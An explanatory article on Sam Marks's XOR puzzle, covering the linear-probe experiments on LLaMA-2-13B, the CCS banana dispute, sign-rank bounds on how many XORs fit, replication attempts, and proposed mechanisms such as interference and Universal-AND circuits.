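# Sam Marks's XOR puzzle: do language models linearly represent XORs of arbitrary features?

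## What is the XOR puzzle, and where did it come from?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers at each of its layers before it predicts the next word. Interpretability researchers study what information those numbers carry, often with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a given property of the text from the numbers. In January 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks reported that linear probes can pick up the exclusive or (XOR) of two unrelated properties. An XOR is true when exactly one of its two parts is true, as when a statement begins with "Alice" or contains the word "not", but not both. The puzzle is that a model has no evident use for such a combination, and if models nevertheless keep one in readable form for any two properties, linear probes should fail far more often than they do.

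### Features, activations and probes

A feature here is a property of the input that is true or false, such as "the statement contains the word *not*". At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Marks took these activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. In LLaMA-2-13B, the Meta model Marks studied, each vector has 5,120 entries, so each token corresponds to a point in 5,120-dimensional space.

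A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights form a direction in the space, and the threshold sets where a flat boundary crosses that direction, with "true" on one side and "false" on the other. A researcher fits the weights to texts with known answers, then tests the probe on other texts. If the probe does well on those, the feature is linearly readable.

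Marks's post calls this "linearly represented", but notes that the phrase usually also means that the model uses the direction when it processes the feature. A feature can meet the first definition without the second. For example, a model might not track a feature but still track another one that coincides with it throughout the data, and a probe would then score perfectly on both.

### Why one line cannot cut off XOR

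If a model stores feature a along one axis and feature b along a second, perpendicular axis, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then every input lands on a corner of a square: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1). "a and b", written a∧b, is true only at (1,1), and the line a + b = 1.5 separates that corner from the other three. "a or b" is false only at (0,0), which the line a + b = 0.5 separates from the rest.

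XOR, written a⊕b, is true at (1,0) and (0,1), which are diagonally opposite corners of the square, and false at the other two corners. The two diagonals share a midpoint, so any weighted sum of a and b has the same average over the true corners as over the false ones. It therefore cannot be above a threshold at both true corners and below it at both false ones. Of the sixteen Boolean functions of two features, XOR and its negation are the only two that a line cannot separate. A line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly. OR matches XOR everywhere except (1,1), so if the corners are equally common, a probe can reach 75% accuracy on XOR with no XOR information.

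A third dimension solves the problem. For values of 0 and 1,

a⊕b = a + b − 2(a∧b).

The right-hand side is a weighted sum, so a probe can compute it as long as a∧b is available as a separate number. A probe can read AND off the square by comparing a + b with a threshold, but the result of that comparison isn't stored in the activations. To store a∧b, the network needs a nonlinear step. It could, for instance, compute a + b − 1 and replace negative values with zero, which gives 1 at the corner (1,1) and 0 at the others. Using this number as a third coordinate lifts that corner out of the plane. The four points then form a tetrahedron, and a flat plane can separate any set of its corners from the rest, so a probe can read all sixteen functions. Storing a⊕b as the third coordinate has the same effect.

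If a model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their AND, provided that activations cluster around four corners, one for each combination of true and false, with little spread compared with the distance between them. One reader of Marks's post gave a counterexample without such clustering, and Marks conceded the point. Suppose two numbers vary evenly between 0 and 1, and each feature is true when its number exceeds one half. Both features are then true only in a small square in one corner of a larger square, and no single line separates the small square from the rest.

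### The banana experiment

The idea that models store XORs came out of a dispute over contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2023. CCS is meant to find out what a model knows without using labelled answers, since people can only label what they themselves believe. It turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the model on both texts and records its activations. One text is true and the other false, but a far more obvious difference is the last word. To remove that difference, CCS normalises the activations for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

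Then comes the search. CCS trains a linear probe whose output p lies between 0 and 1. Calling the two texts of a pair x⁺ and x⁻, it makes this quantity as small as possible, summed over all pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term rules out the trivial solution of outputting one half every time. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result is above one half.

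Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss cannot distinguish knowledge from any other yes/no property of the questions. For any such property h, a probe that outputs h on x⁺ and 1 − h on x⁻ has a loss of exactly zero, because the outputs add up to one and the smaller of them is zero. Its averaged answer is h. The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not whether they can be linear or whether training would find them, so the team, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran experiments.

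In the first experiment, they used movie reviews from the IMDb dataset and took activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a review and ended by calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative", and the two versions formed a contrast pair. They then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. They trained each method with 50 random seeds, which differed only in the probe's starting weights. On ordinary prompts, CCS recovered the sentiment of the review well. With the extra words, its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, while a substantial number of the CCS probes separated banana reviews from shed reviews with 100% accuracy. Two simpler unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also picked up the extra word. A less outlandish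 distractor, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, had a similar effect on all three methods.

### Marks's objection and Shah's answer

Marks did not see how the banana result was possible. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same output. The consistency loss is largest when both outputs are 1 or both are 0, so CCS should avoid such a probe.

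Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied in the comments that CCS had instead learned a probe for the XOR of "ends in Banana" and "the label is negative".

| End of the text | Ends in "Banana" | Label is negative | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Within each pair the output flips, so the loss is zero. The averaged answer is 1 for banana reviews and 0 for shed reviews, as in the experiment. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because the XOR is true for half of the positive texts and half of the negative texts. The two groups therefore have the same mean along the XOR direction, and subtracting the means leaves the variation in place.

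This only works if the model represents the XOR along its own direction, and Marks found that hard to believe as a general claim about language models. Shah's rationale was that a network storing a, b and a⊕b, the tetrahedron arrangement, can read off any Boolean function of a and b in later layers, which might well be useful. Shah also pointed out that CCS depends on an XOR even when it works as intended. Whether "the sentiment of this example is positive" is true depends on whether the label matches the review, and a match is the negation of an XOR. Normalisation aggressive enough to remove the banana XOR would therefore be likely to remove the truth too.

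That last point seems right, and it makes the banana result less strange, but it does little to support a general rule. A model has good reason to work out whether a label fits a review, but no known reason to combine the label with an unrelated "Banana". Shah's direct evidence was also thin. It consisted of plots that the team had left out of the paper, and Shah could not recall whether they came from the banana experiment or from one with another distractor. Shah did not claim a general rule either, writing that three dimensions might sometimes be too many for two features, and that XORs might be especially useful where a "Yes" or "No" follows a statement. Shah guessed that the pattern would appear in other natural contexts, but labelled this speculation.

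### The claim in its strongest form

Marks set out to refute the idea by experiment but became convinced that XORs of quite arbitrary features were readable. In the January 2024 post, Marks named the general claim "representation of arbitrary XORs", or RAX. In its strongest form, the claim is that whenever a and b are linearly readable in a language model, a⊕b is too, even when the model has no reason to compute it. For example, a model might represent "has positive sentiment" and "relates to soccer" in layer 5, and by layer 6 also represent "has positive sentiment or relates to soccer, but not both". Marks formulated this strong version, and according to the post, Shah did not expect it to hold for arbitrary features.

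Two consequences made RAX look absurd. One is that a probe trained to detect some feature should fail whenever an unrelated feature differs between the training and test texts. In practice, probes often still work after such shifts.

The other concerns the number of features. If a, b and c are readable, RAX implies that a⊕b, a⊕c and b⊕c are too. Applying RAX again to these features adds a⊕b⊕c. In general, every non-empty subset of the original features has its own readable XOR, which is true when an odd number of the subset's members are true. A model with N original features would therefore have 2^N − 1 readable features, or about 10^30 if N is 100.

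Marks saw two possible ways around this. XORs might take up no extra capacity because they arise as a by-product of other computation, or models might represent XORs of pairs of features but not of larger groups.

### How many XORs fit into a model

The first explanation has a limit, because even accidental XORs take up dimensions. A commenter on the post asked, as a purely mathematical question, whether any function can map n true/false features to points in space so that a linear probe can find every one of their XORs. Another commenter showed that this takes roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions or more.

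The proof uses a table with a column for each of the 2^n combinations of feature values and a row for each of the 2^n subsets of features. An entry is +1 if an even number of the features in the row's subset are true in the column's combination, and −1 if an odd number are. Any two rows agree in exactly half their places, so the table is a Hadamard matrix. The proof then assigns an activation vector to each column and a probe to each row. The table's *sign-rank* is the smallest dimension in which the probes can get every sign right. Jürgen Forster published a lower bound on sign-rank in 2002. As *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (Bindua, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) restates it, the sign-rank of an N × N table is at least N divided by the table's operator norm, which is the largest factor by which the table can stretch a vector. The operator norm of an N × N Hadamard matrix is √N,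 so its sign-rank is at least √N, which is 2^(n/2) here because N = 2^n.

The theorem's proof relies on a result by Forster, who showed that a change of coordinates can give every activation vector length one and spread the vectors evenly over all d dimensions. If we also scale the probes to length one, each probe's squared scores average 1/d. No score exceeds one in absolute value, so the absolute scores average at least 1/d. If every sign is right, multiplying each score by its table entry gives the score's absolute value, so these products sum to at least N²/d over the whole table. That sum is also at most N times the table's operator norm, which is √N. So N²/d is at most N√N, which means d is at least √N.

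In LLaMA-2-13B, d is 5,120, which makes 5,121 dimensions when the probe's threshold is counted. Twenty-four features require at least 2^12 = 4,096 dimensions, and 25 require at least about 5,793, so n can be at most 24, regardless of how the XORs arise.

The true maximum may well be lower than 24. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) gives a construction that needs only 3^(n/2) dimensions for even n. It fits 14 features into 2,187 dimensions, so the limit for this model is somewhere from 14 to 24. The limit is lower if a probe's output must be close to the correct value of +1 or −1, rather than just on the right side of a threshold. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) shows that this stricter standard requires more than (1 − 2ε)·2^n dimensions, where ε is half the average squared error. For small errors, 5,120 dimensions can then fit about 12 features.

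Forster's bound applies to probes that never err, but Marks's definition requires only accurate ones, a difference the comment thread did not discuss. Bindua and colleagues studied probes that may each misclassify a fraction ε of the inputs. The number of dimensions needed is then at most n^(O(√n·log(1/ε))), which grows far more slowly than 2^(n/2), and the lower bound they could prove is only proportional to n. The figure of 24 therefore rules out RAX for probes that never err, but implies little about probes that sometimes do.

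The bound also assumes that the features occur in every combination, which real features mostly don't. A sentence about soccer, for example, is rarely also about tax law. This sparsity lets models represent far more single features than they have dimensions by storing them along directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that on the order of k²·log m dimensions are enough to keep m features linearly readable if no more than k are active at once. But the unrestricted claim is that XORs of *any* features are linearly readable, so 25 features that do occur in every combination are enough to refute it.

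Neither objection from size has much force against XORs of only two or three features. *Sharp Logarithmic-Product Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices* (2026) puts the sign-rank of the table for three features at exactly five, so five dimensions are enough for all their XORs. The number of XORs also stays manageable, since a hundred features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

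## What did the experiments show, and how well do they hold up?

A test of RAX needs two features that a language model represents but has no reason to combine. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, made such features from 1,500 statements about cities, some true and some false, each paired with its negation. Marks put "Alice:" in front of both sentences in half of the pairs and "Bob:" in front of both in the other half. These sentences are much simpler than the movie-review prompts from the CCS work, which Marks disliked partly because it was unclear whether small models understood them.

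Each sentence then has three features. The feature has_alice is true if the sentence starts with "Alice:", has_not is true if it contains the word "not", and label is true if the sentence is correct.

| Sentence | has_alice | has_not | label | has_alice⊕has_not | has_not⊕label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
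| Alice: The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Marks ran the sentences through LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the residual stream at layer 14, at the final full stop. Every sentence ends in the same full stop, so anything a probe detects there must have come from earlier words through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Marks then trained linear probes on 2,400 of the sentences (80%) using logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the probe's output, read as a probability, fits the known answers as well as possible. The other 600 sentences were used for testing. A probe with 5,120 weights can usually fit 2,400 examples perfectly even if the answers are random, so only accuracy on the test sentences is meaningful.

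### The 75% baseline

A probe with no information scores about 50% on has_alice or has_not alone. For their XOR, only a score clearly above 75% is evidence of an XOR, because an OR probe can reach 75%. The four combinations of has_alice and has_not contain 750 sentences each, and OR is wrong only on Alice's negated sentences. With 600 test sentences, the standard error at 75% is about 1.8 percentage points, so a probe with 75% accuracy can't score nearly 100% by luck.

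A probe without XOR information can also do worse than 75%, because logistic regression doesn't necessarily find the OR probe. If the four corners of the square from the previous section hold equally many examples, the best fit sets every weight to zero, since changing the weights to improve the fit at one corner worsens it as much elsewhere. If the numbers differ slightly, the fitted probe correctly classifies the corners with more than the average number of examples, which can be one, two or three of the four. Scores near 25%, 50% and 75% are therefore all compatible with a network that stores the two features and nothing else about them.

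### Near-perfect probes

Marks found probes with "perfect or very-near-perfect accuracy" for the XOR in every case tried, including has_alice⊕has_not.

In a second experiment, Marks took the plain statements and the negations separately and subtracted each group's mean activation vector from the activations in that group. The two groups then have the same mean, so no linear probe can read has_not well. Probes for has_alice⊕has_not and has_not⊕label still worked. This is a harder test than the first because it also disables the OR probe. Without a readable has_not, that probe can only detect "Alice", and its output matches has_alice⊕has_not on every plain statement and on no negation, so it scores 50%. The subtraction is much like the normalisation in CCS, and the result supports Shah's claim that an XOR can survive that normalisation.

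Marks tried two other setups. In one, the sentence ended with "Alice" or "Bob", and the activations came from that name. In the other, each input was random text generated by LLaMA-13B, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The two features were has_true and has_banana, and their XOR was readable too.

But the XOR accounts for much less of the variation in the activations than the two features it combines. Marks looked at the city data with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The feature has_not lies along the first direction and has_alice along the third, while their XOR only starts to become visible from about the sixth. One reader pointed out that the XOR's two classes still overlap in Marks's plot of directions 7 to 10, and separating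 them may take further directions with even less variation. A logistic regression probe can still detect the XOR because it can put large weights on directions along which the activations hardly vary.

### Which of the XORs are arbitrary?

The last column of the table, has_not⊕label, is 1 whenever the claim without the "not" is true. It is 1 for the sentence denying that Chicago is in the United States, and 0 for the sentence correctly denying that Oslo is in Venezuela. A model processing a negated sentence would benefit from computing whether the city is in the country and then flipping the answer. Whether the city is in the country could just as well be called the original feature, and the feature label its XOR with has_not. So it is unsurprising that a probe can read has_not⊕label, and this shouldn't count as evidence for RAX.

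Marks chose has_alice⊕has_not because it has no natural interpretation of this kind. Marks also listed has_alice⊕label among the XORs that need explaining, and it has no such interpretation either. It is true when Alice is wrong or Bob is right. That could be useful if one speaker were more reliable, but exactly half of each speaker's sentences are true, because every statement has the same prefix as its negation.

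Shah was less sure that has_alice⊕has_not is useless. Shah wrote in the comments that it is hard to know what helps a model predict the next word, and that taking an XOR with has_not might be the right way to capture the effect of a "not". A model could do this for many features and use only some of the results. In a reply in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, Marks called this a sensible hypothesis and named has_true⊕has_banana as the stronger example of an XOR that is clearly not useful.

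That seems right, since neither "banana" nor "shed" systematically changes the meaning of the word before it. But the two words are adjacent, so a model might process "true banana" as a phrase. has_alice⊕has_not doesn't have that problem, and has_true⊕has_banana doesn't involve a "not", so neither phrase processing nor negation alone would explain both results.

### The network with shuffled weights

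To check whether any large network would pass this test, trained or not, Marks repeated the city experiment after shuffling the entries within each of LLaMA-2-13B's sets of weights. Shuffling destroys what the model learned in training but keeps many statistical properties of the weights, so Marks preferred it to drawing new random weights.

Probes could still read has_alice and has_not from the shuffled network. This is unsurprising, because even a scrambled network always represents the word "Alice" by the same vector, and some trace of that vector reaches the full stop. Probes could not read label, because the network no longer encoded facts about geography. Most importantly, the probe for has_alice⊕has_not did not beat 75% accuracy. Marks thinks this counts against the idea that XORs appear by chance in any deep network, which the next section discusses along with other explanations.

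A reader noticed that some of the accuracies in the control were below 50%, although a probe with no useful information should do no worse than guessing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the training and test sentences were independent of each other. While answering, Marks realised that they weren't. Suppose the data contain ten sentences about India, five true and five false, and the random split puts all five true ones and three of the false ones into the training set. The probe learns to associate "India" with true sentences, so it gets the two test sentences wrong, because both are false. More generally, any accidental pattern in the training set comes with the opposite pattern in the test set.

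The design of the data makes this worse. Each statement and its negation contain the same city and the same prefix, so they have opposite values of label and of has_alice⊕has_not. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that has memorised the city gets the test statement wrong.

This flaw lowers test accuracy, so it can't explain the near-perfect scores from the intact model. It does weaken the control a little, because it could have hidden a faint XOR signal in the shuffled network by keeping the score at or below 75%.

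As a simple fix, one reader suggested drawing the training and test sets separately from the full data, with replacement, and accepting that some sentences would be in both. Marks instead reran the probes on 10,000 new inputs. Each was random text from LLaMA-13B, followed by either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". The label for these inputs was whether the most likely token had followed the text. Marks described the rerun mainly as a sanity check that accuracies far below 50% don't occur with a larger dataset, and Greenblatt accepted the explanation.

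The rerun doesn't settle what the shuffled network does with XORs, though. Marks was surprised at how badly a probe did on has_true, evidently in the shuffled network, and thought this was because "true" or "false" came one word before the position the activations were taken from. RAX only concerns features that are themselves readable, so if a probe can't read has_true, its failure on has_true⊕has_banana doesn't test RAX. Marks thought a closer look would need features that don't depend on single words and are clearly linearly readable, which label was not.

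### Attempts to repeat the result

Marks's near-perfect scores all come from one model, and two people who tried the experiment on other models got weaker results. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, reported one of these results in the comments. Gao randomly sampled 100,000 Amazon product reviews, put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each as Marks had done, and probed an internal model for the name, the sentiment of the review and the XOR of the two. The probes for the name and the sentiment were more than 90% accurate, while the XOR probe's accuracy varied by layer and reached at most 75%.

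This result is hard to interpret. At face value, it is a counterexample to the strong form of RAX, since both features were readable and their XOR was not. But if a probe reads the name perfectly and the sentiment with 90% accuracy, the XOR of its two answers is right 90% of the time, while their OR matches the true XOR only 70% of the time, because the sentiment errors lower this baseline too. A score of 75% is slightly above that baseline, so it could reflect a weak XOR signal, or none if the sentiment probe was better than 90%. Gao labelled the result "low confidence" and promised an update. Marks asked for the data and hoped to try them on LLaMA-2-13B, but neither posted a further result in the thread.

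The other attempt used Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models with copies saved throughout training, so researchers can check when an ability appears. Clément Dumas, then a master's student who had given Marks feedback on the post, reported that the XOR probe beat 75% only in the last layer and at training step 16,000. With several layers and many saved copies to test, a single score above the baseline could be chance. Dumas's modified version of Marks's code, *geometry of truth*, can run the experiment on other models and at different stages of Pythia's training, but its description includes no results.

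Small models may have less capacity to represent XORs, or less use for them, so results from Pythia-70m are weak evidence about LLaMA-2-13B, which is almost 200 times as large. Gao's result would matter more if it held up, because the strong claim is about language models in general.

A brief search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no direct replication on a newer language model. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses Marks's finding, but its evidence comes from a small artificial network. It reports that a linear probe can read the XOR of two of that network's inputs, though the probe's weight vector is about 2.4 times as long as that of a probe for a single input. This fits the faintness of the XOR in Marks's data, but it can't show how often language models behave this way.

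The closest later test on language models is evidence against RAX. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) examines five Boolean tasks at six layers each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. Probes separated the single features perfectly at every layer tested, but the paper concludes that a linear probe is not enough for XOR-like combinations at any depth and that they require a quadratic probe, which can also multiply activations with each other. In one comparison over five random seeds, a linear probe averaged 0.501, which is chance, and a quadratic probe scored 1.000.

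The paper backs this with a proof that if the activations are only a linear re-encoding of a and b, a linear probe can't find a⊕b, however much data it is trained on. This is the square from the previous section. Marks found that LLaMA-2-13B's activations contain something more than a and b, but the proof can't establish whether another model's do, so that has to be measured. The Pythia measurements suggest that the activations of models with up to 410 million parameters don't, which agrees with what Dumas saw in nearly all of Pythia-70m. Nobody in this exchange ran the same sentences through a series of models of increasing size, which would show whether XORs become readable with scale or whether LLaMA-2-13B is unusual.

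## Why would a model make useless XORs readable?

A probe can read a⊕b if the activations represent a∧b, or any other function of a and b that isn't a weighted sum of the two, along a separate direction. One commenter on Marks's post concluded that once a model computes such a function, XOR becomes readable without further computation. Marks replied that this doesn't explain why a model would compute any such function for features as unrelated as has_alice and has_not, which it has no obvious reason to do.

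Shah thought XORs might be useful to the model or might be a side effect of other computation. In either case, Shah expected derived features, which are Boolean combinations of basic features, to be less salient than the basic features, which the model tracks for their own sake. This means that activations should vary less along the directions of derived features, as they did in Marks's city data. Some XORs can still be basic features, such as whether the answer in a contrast pair is true. Shah thought that usefulness explained XORs like this one and side effects explained the rest.

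### XORs as useful computations

The pseudonymous writer gwern made the best case that computing these XORs is useful. A transformer's first layers receive no running summary of the task, so they run before the network has determined which results later layers will need. It could therefore help to compute many functions early and use attention to select the useful ones later. gwern compared this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network computes many complicated functions of an input and training adjusts only a simple readout. Another reader objected that even early attention heads can look at all the previous tokens, so the first layers may have more information than gwern assumed.

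gwern's account makes predictions. XORs without a clear use should disappear as a model's predictions become nearly perfect, or when training rewards sparse networks. Deleting them from an ordinary model should make it worse at learning from examples in its prompt. A related suggestion, that training favours representations from which a probe can read as many things as possible, predicts that XOR probes get worse in layers before the fourteenth, the one Marks used. Nobody in the thread reported any of these tests on LLaMA-2-13B.

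Marks's main difficulty with the usefulness explanation was that training can't have favoured an XOR like has_true⊕has_banana for its own sake, so the model would have to have learned to compute many XORs as a general rule. That rule would also produce XORs of three or more features. Shah had argued that training would never develop these because they are less useful, but by the same reasoning it wouldn't develop useless XORs of two features either. To combine basic features with each other but not with existing XORs, the model would apparently need some record of which directions are basic.

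Shah thought a model would not need a separate record of which features are basic, because training could give larger weights to the computation of basic features, since those features do more to improve predictions. Marks replied that the difference in weights would itself be such a record, and that researchers might use it to find a model's basic features.

Shah's suggestion that models habitually take XORs with has_not avoids the problem of larger groups. Taking the XOR with has_not a second time gives back the original feature, so this doesn't lead to ever longer combinations. But the suggestion doesn't explain has_true⊕has_banana.

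Computing XORs for many more pairs of features would also take many more parameters. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network's number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features it computes. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, while LLaMA-2-13B has 13 billion parameters. If usefulness explains why models compute XORs, they must compute them for only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

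### XORs as side effects

Marks thought the most likely explanation was that XORs become readable as a side effect of computing other features. Suppose a is "the first name is Michael" and b is "the last name is Jordan". Computing a∧b is useful because the full name identifies a famous person, and a probe can then get the XOR as a + b − 2(a∧b). The model doesn't need to compute a∧b exactly. If it computes many features that are each somewhat more common when a and b are both true than you would expect from a and b separately, a probe can add up these weak signals.

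But near-perfect accuracy requires either many features with the right correlation or a few with very little noise. Marks found both surprising because a and b were arbitrary in his experiments.

The commenter Hoagy suggested that such signals could arise for any pair if the model represents feature a slightly differently when b is present. Several attention heads may carry a to the full stop, and some of these may also carry b. Each head has a fixed total of attention, so a head that attends to b has less left for a. Neurons that respond to both features could interfere in a similar way. Hoagy expected training to leave this interference in place because allowing it lets a model fit more computation into the same number of layers.

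The interference must change the direction in which the model writes a, as well as the strength. If b only weakened a's contribution, the four combinations of a and b would still lie in a plane with their diagonals crossing, and no linear probe could read the XOR. Shared heads can change the direction because each head writes a in a somewhat different direction, so the direction of their sum changes when one head contributes less.

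If one feature's direction changes even slightly with the value of another, that can be enough to make their XOR readable. Suppose a and b are each +1 or −1, and the activations are (a, b, 0.1ab). The model then represents a along (1, 0, 0.1) when b is +1 and along (1, 0, −0.1) when b is −1, two directions about 11 degrees apart. The product ab is −1 exactly when the XOR is true, so a probe only has to check the sign of the third number. If that number also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the probe is right about 99.96% of the time. Yet the third number accounts for only 0.5% of the variance due to the features (0.01 out of 2.01). Marks found the same combination of a very accurate probe and an XOR that accounts for very little of the variance. The probe's accuracy depends on low noise, and falls to 84% if the standard deviation is 0.1.

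The signal can also be spread across many axes, as in Marks's account. If each of 100 axes contains 0.01ab and independent noise of 0.03, a probe on one axis is right only 63% of the time. Adding all 100 multiplies the signal by 100 but the noise only by 10, which raises accuracy to 99.96%. So no single component has to track a∧b closely, as long as many components respond to both features.

Interference would also explain why models don't have readable XORs of every possible group of features. Shah's decay postulate says that an XOR is weaker the more basic features it combines. If a third feature c changed the 0.1ab term by a tenth, it would add only 0.01abc, too little to read reliably against noise of 0.03. Models would then have readable XORs of many pairs but few larger groups. Another commenter predicted that the most salient features would have readable XORs with many others, and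 faint features with few. Interference should have this effect too, and if it does, the strong form of RAX is false.

Hoagy expected some of this signal even in small models. Dumas's attempt with Pythia-70m gives that little support.

### Random networks and repeated inputs

If XORs are a side effect of how networks compute, they might appear even without training. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, tested this by passing lists of +1s and −1s through ten layers with random weights. Each layer added its output to its input, as in a transformer, and used ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. Probes could not read XORs when every entry in the list was a separate feature, but they could when Roger made the input highly redundant by joining many copies of a shorter list.

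Copies matter because a layer with d outputs can reproduce at most d uncorrelated quantities by weighted sums, and if the features are independent, the XORs of different pairs are uncorrelated. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, so with 100 outputs, weighted sums can account on average for only about 2% of the variance of an XOR. With fifty copies of each feature there are 5,000 outputs, so this limit no longer prevents weighted sums from reproducing every XOR.

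Roger noted that transformers often store information redundantly, but perhaps not redundantly enough to make useless XORs readable. Marks thought the explanation might be that transformers store information more redundantly than expected.

### The Universal-AND problem

The counting argument is much weaker for sparse features, since most pairs of them are almost never true together. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied this case using a problem they call Universal-AND. A network receives m true/false inputs, at most s of which are true at once. A linear readout from one layer of ReLU neurons must give the AND of every pair to within an error ε. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons.

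Their solution shares neurons between pairs. Each neuron adds up a small random selection of the inputs and subtracts one, so it is active only if at least two of its inputs are true. The probe reads a∧b by averaging the neurons whose selections include both a and b. Other true inputs can change the outputs of some of these neurons, but rarely many at once, because few inputs are true and few neurons share any given three inputs. For fixed s, the number of neurons needed is about 1/ε² times a power of log m. If the inputs are in superposition, the number needed grows faster, but still more slowly than m.

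This standard is stricter than Marks's. A probe can classify an XOR correctly by only a tiny margin, and Hänni and colleagues show that later neurons can't necessarily compute with features separated by so little. A researcher may therefore be able to read an XOR that is of little use to the model, which makes it more plausible that such XORs are side effects.

They also prove that the selections needn't be designed, since a layer with random Gaussian weights and enough neurons will almost certainly solve the problem. To read a∧b, the probe adds the neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign and subtracts the others. If only one of the two features is true, the additions and subtractions cancel on average. If both are true, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs counteract each other, so the total is positive. Since a and b remain available in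 the residual stream, a probe can combine them with this AND to get the XOR.

An early reader of the work wrote that it "probably incidentally answers" Marks's puzzle, insofar as real networks use such tricks. In a test with 100 neurons, the team first trained whole networks to produce the ANDs or XORs of all pairs, then gave the first layer new random weights, froze it and trained only the readout. The errors were comparably small with trained and random first layers. Most were below 1/4, the error a probe can achieve without any neurons for AND but not for XOR. The team called the evidence weak because they hadn't settled how small an error should count as success.

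### A circuit that training finds

Adam Newgas's *Compressed Computation* examines what a network learns when trained on this problem. The standard setup had 100 inputs, three of them true at a time, and 1,000 neurons. After training, every neuron read every input, rather than only a few as in the sparse solution. Each neuron gave each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern.

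For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, this divides the neurons into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both, B1 only for v₁, B2 only for v₂, and C for neither. With a constant of 0.05 added to each neuron's sum, and ignoring the other inputs, their outputs are:

| v₁ | v₂ | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
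| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second-to-last column is AND and the last is XOR. The XOR formula works because C is active only when both inputs are false. Subtracting C from B1 leaves 0.15 when v₁ alone is true and zero otherwise, and subtracting it from B2 does the same for v₂. Adding the two results and dividing by 0.15 gives the XOR. Another weighted sum can pick out the case where both are true, so a probe can read any of the sixteen functions of v₁ and v₂ from the same neurons. The other inputs add noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each class removes most of it.

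Newgas trained this network only on ANDs, so the readable XORs are a side effect in Shah's sense. But the network needed the AND of every pair of features, whereas a language model has no known need for any function of "Alice" and "not". In a forum post on the same work, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas suggests that XORs may be readable even when the two features aren't logically related. If a model has two separate sets of features and needs ANDs only within each set, it may still use all its neurons for both, since averaging over more neurons reduces the noise. A probe could then read the XOR of a feature from one set and a feature from the other. This is the most direct reply to Marks's question, but Newgas argues for it without testing it.

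### Why did the shuffled model fail?

Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and found a similar pattern of readouts, with errors larger only by a constant factor. This result and the theorem for random weights seem to conflict with Marks's control, in which the XOR probe failed on the shuffled network.

The strength of the features may resolve the conflict. When a random neuron receives two weak signals among many others, the part of its output that depends on both together is roughly proportional to their product. If both signals are ten times weaker, the XOR is a hundred times weaker. In the shuffled model, attention has no learned tendency to pick out "Alice" or "not", so both signals are probably weak by the time they reach the full stop. A probe could still be able to read each feature but not their XOR. Training strengthens the features because they are useful, and the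 XOR would grow with them even though it isn't useful itself. Marks would then be right that XORs don't appear by chance in just any deep network, but they would still be a side effect.

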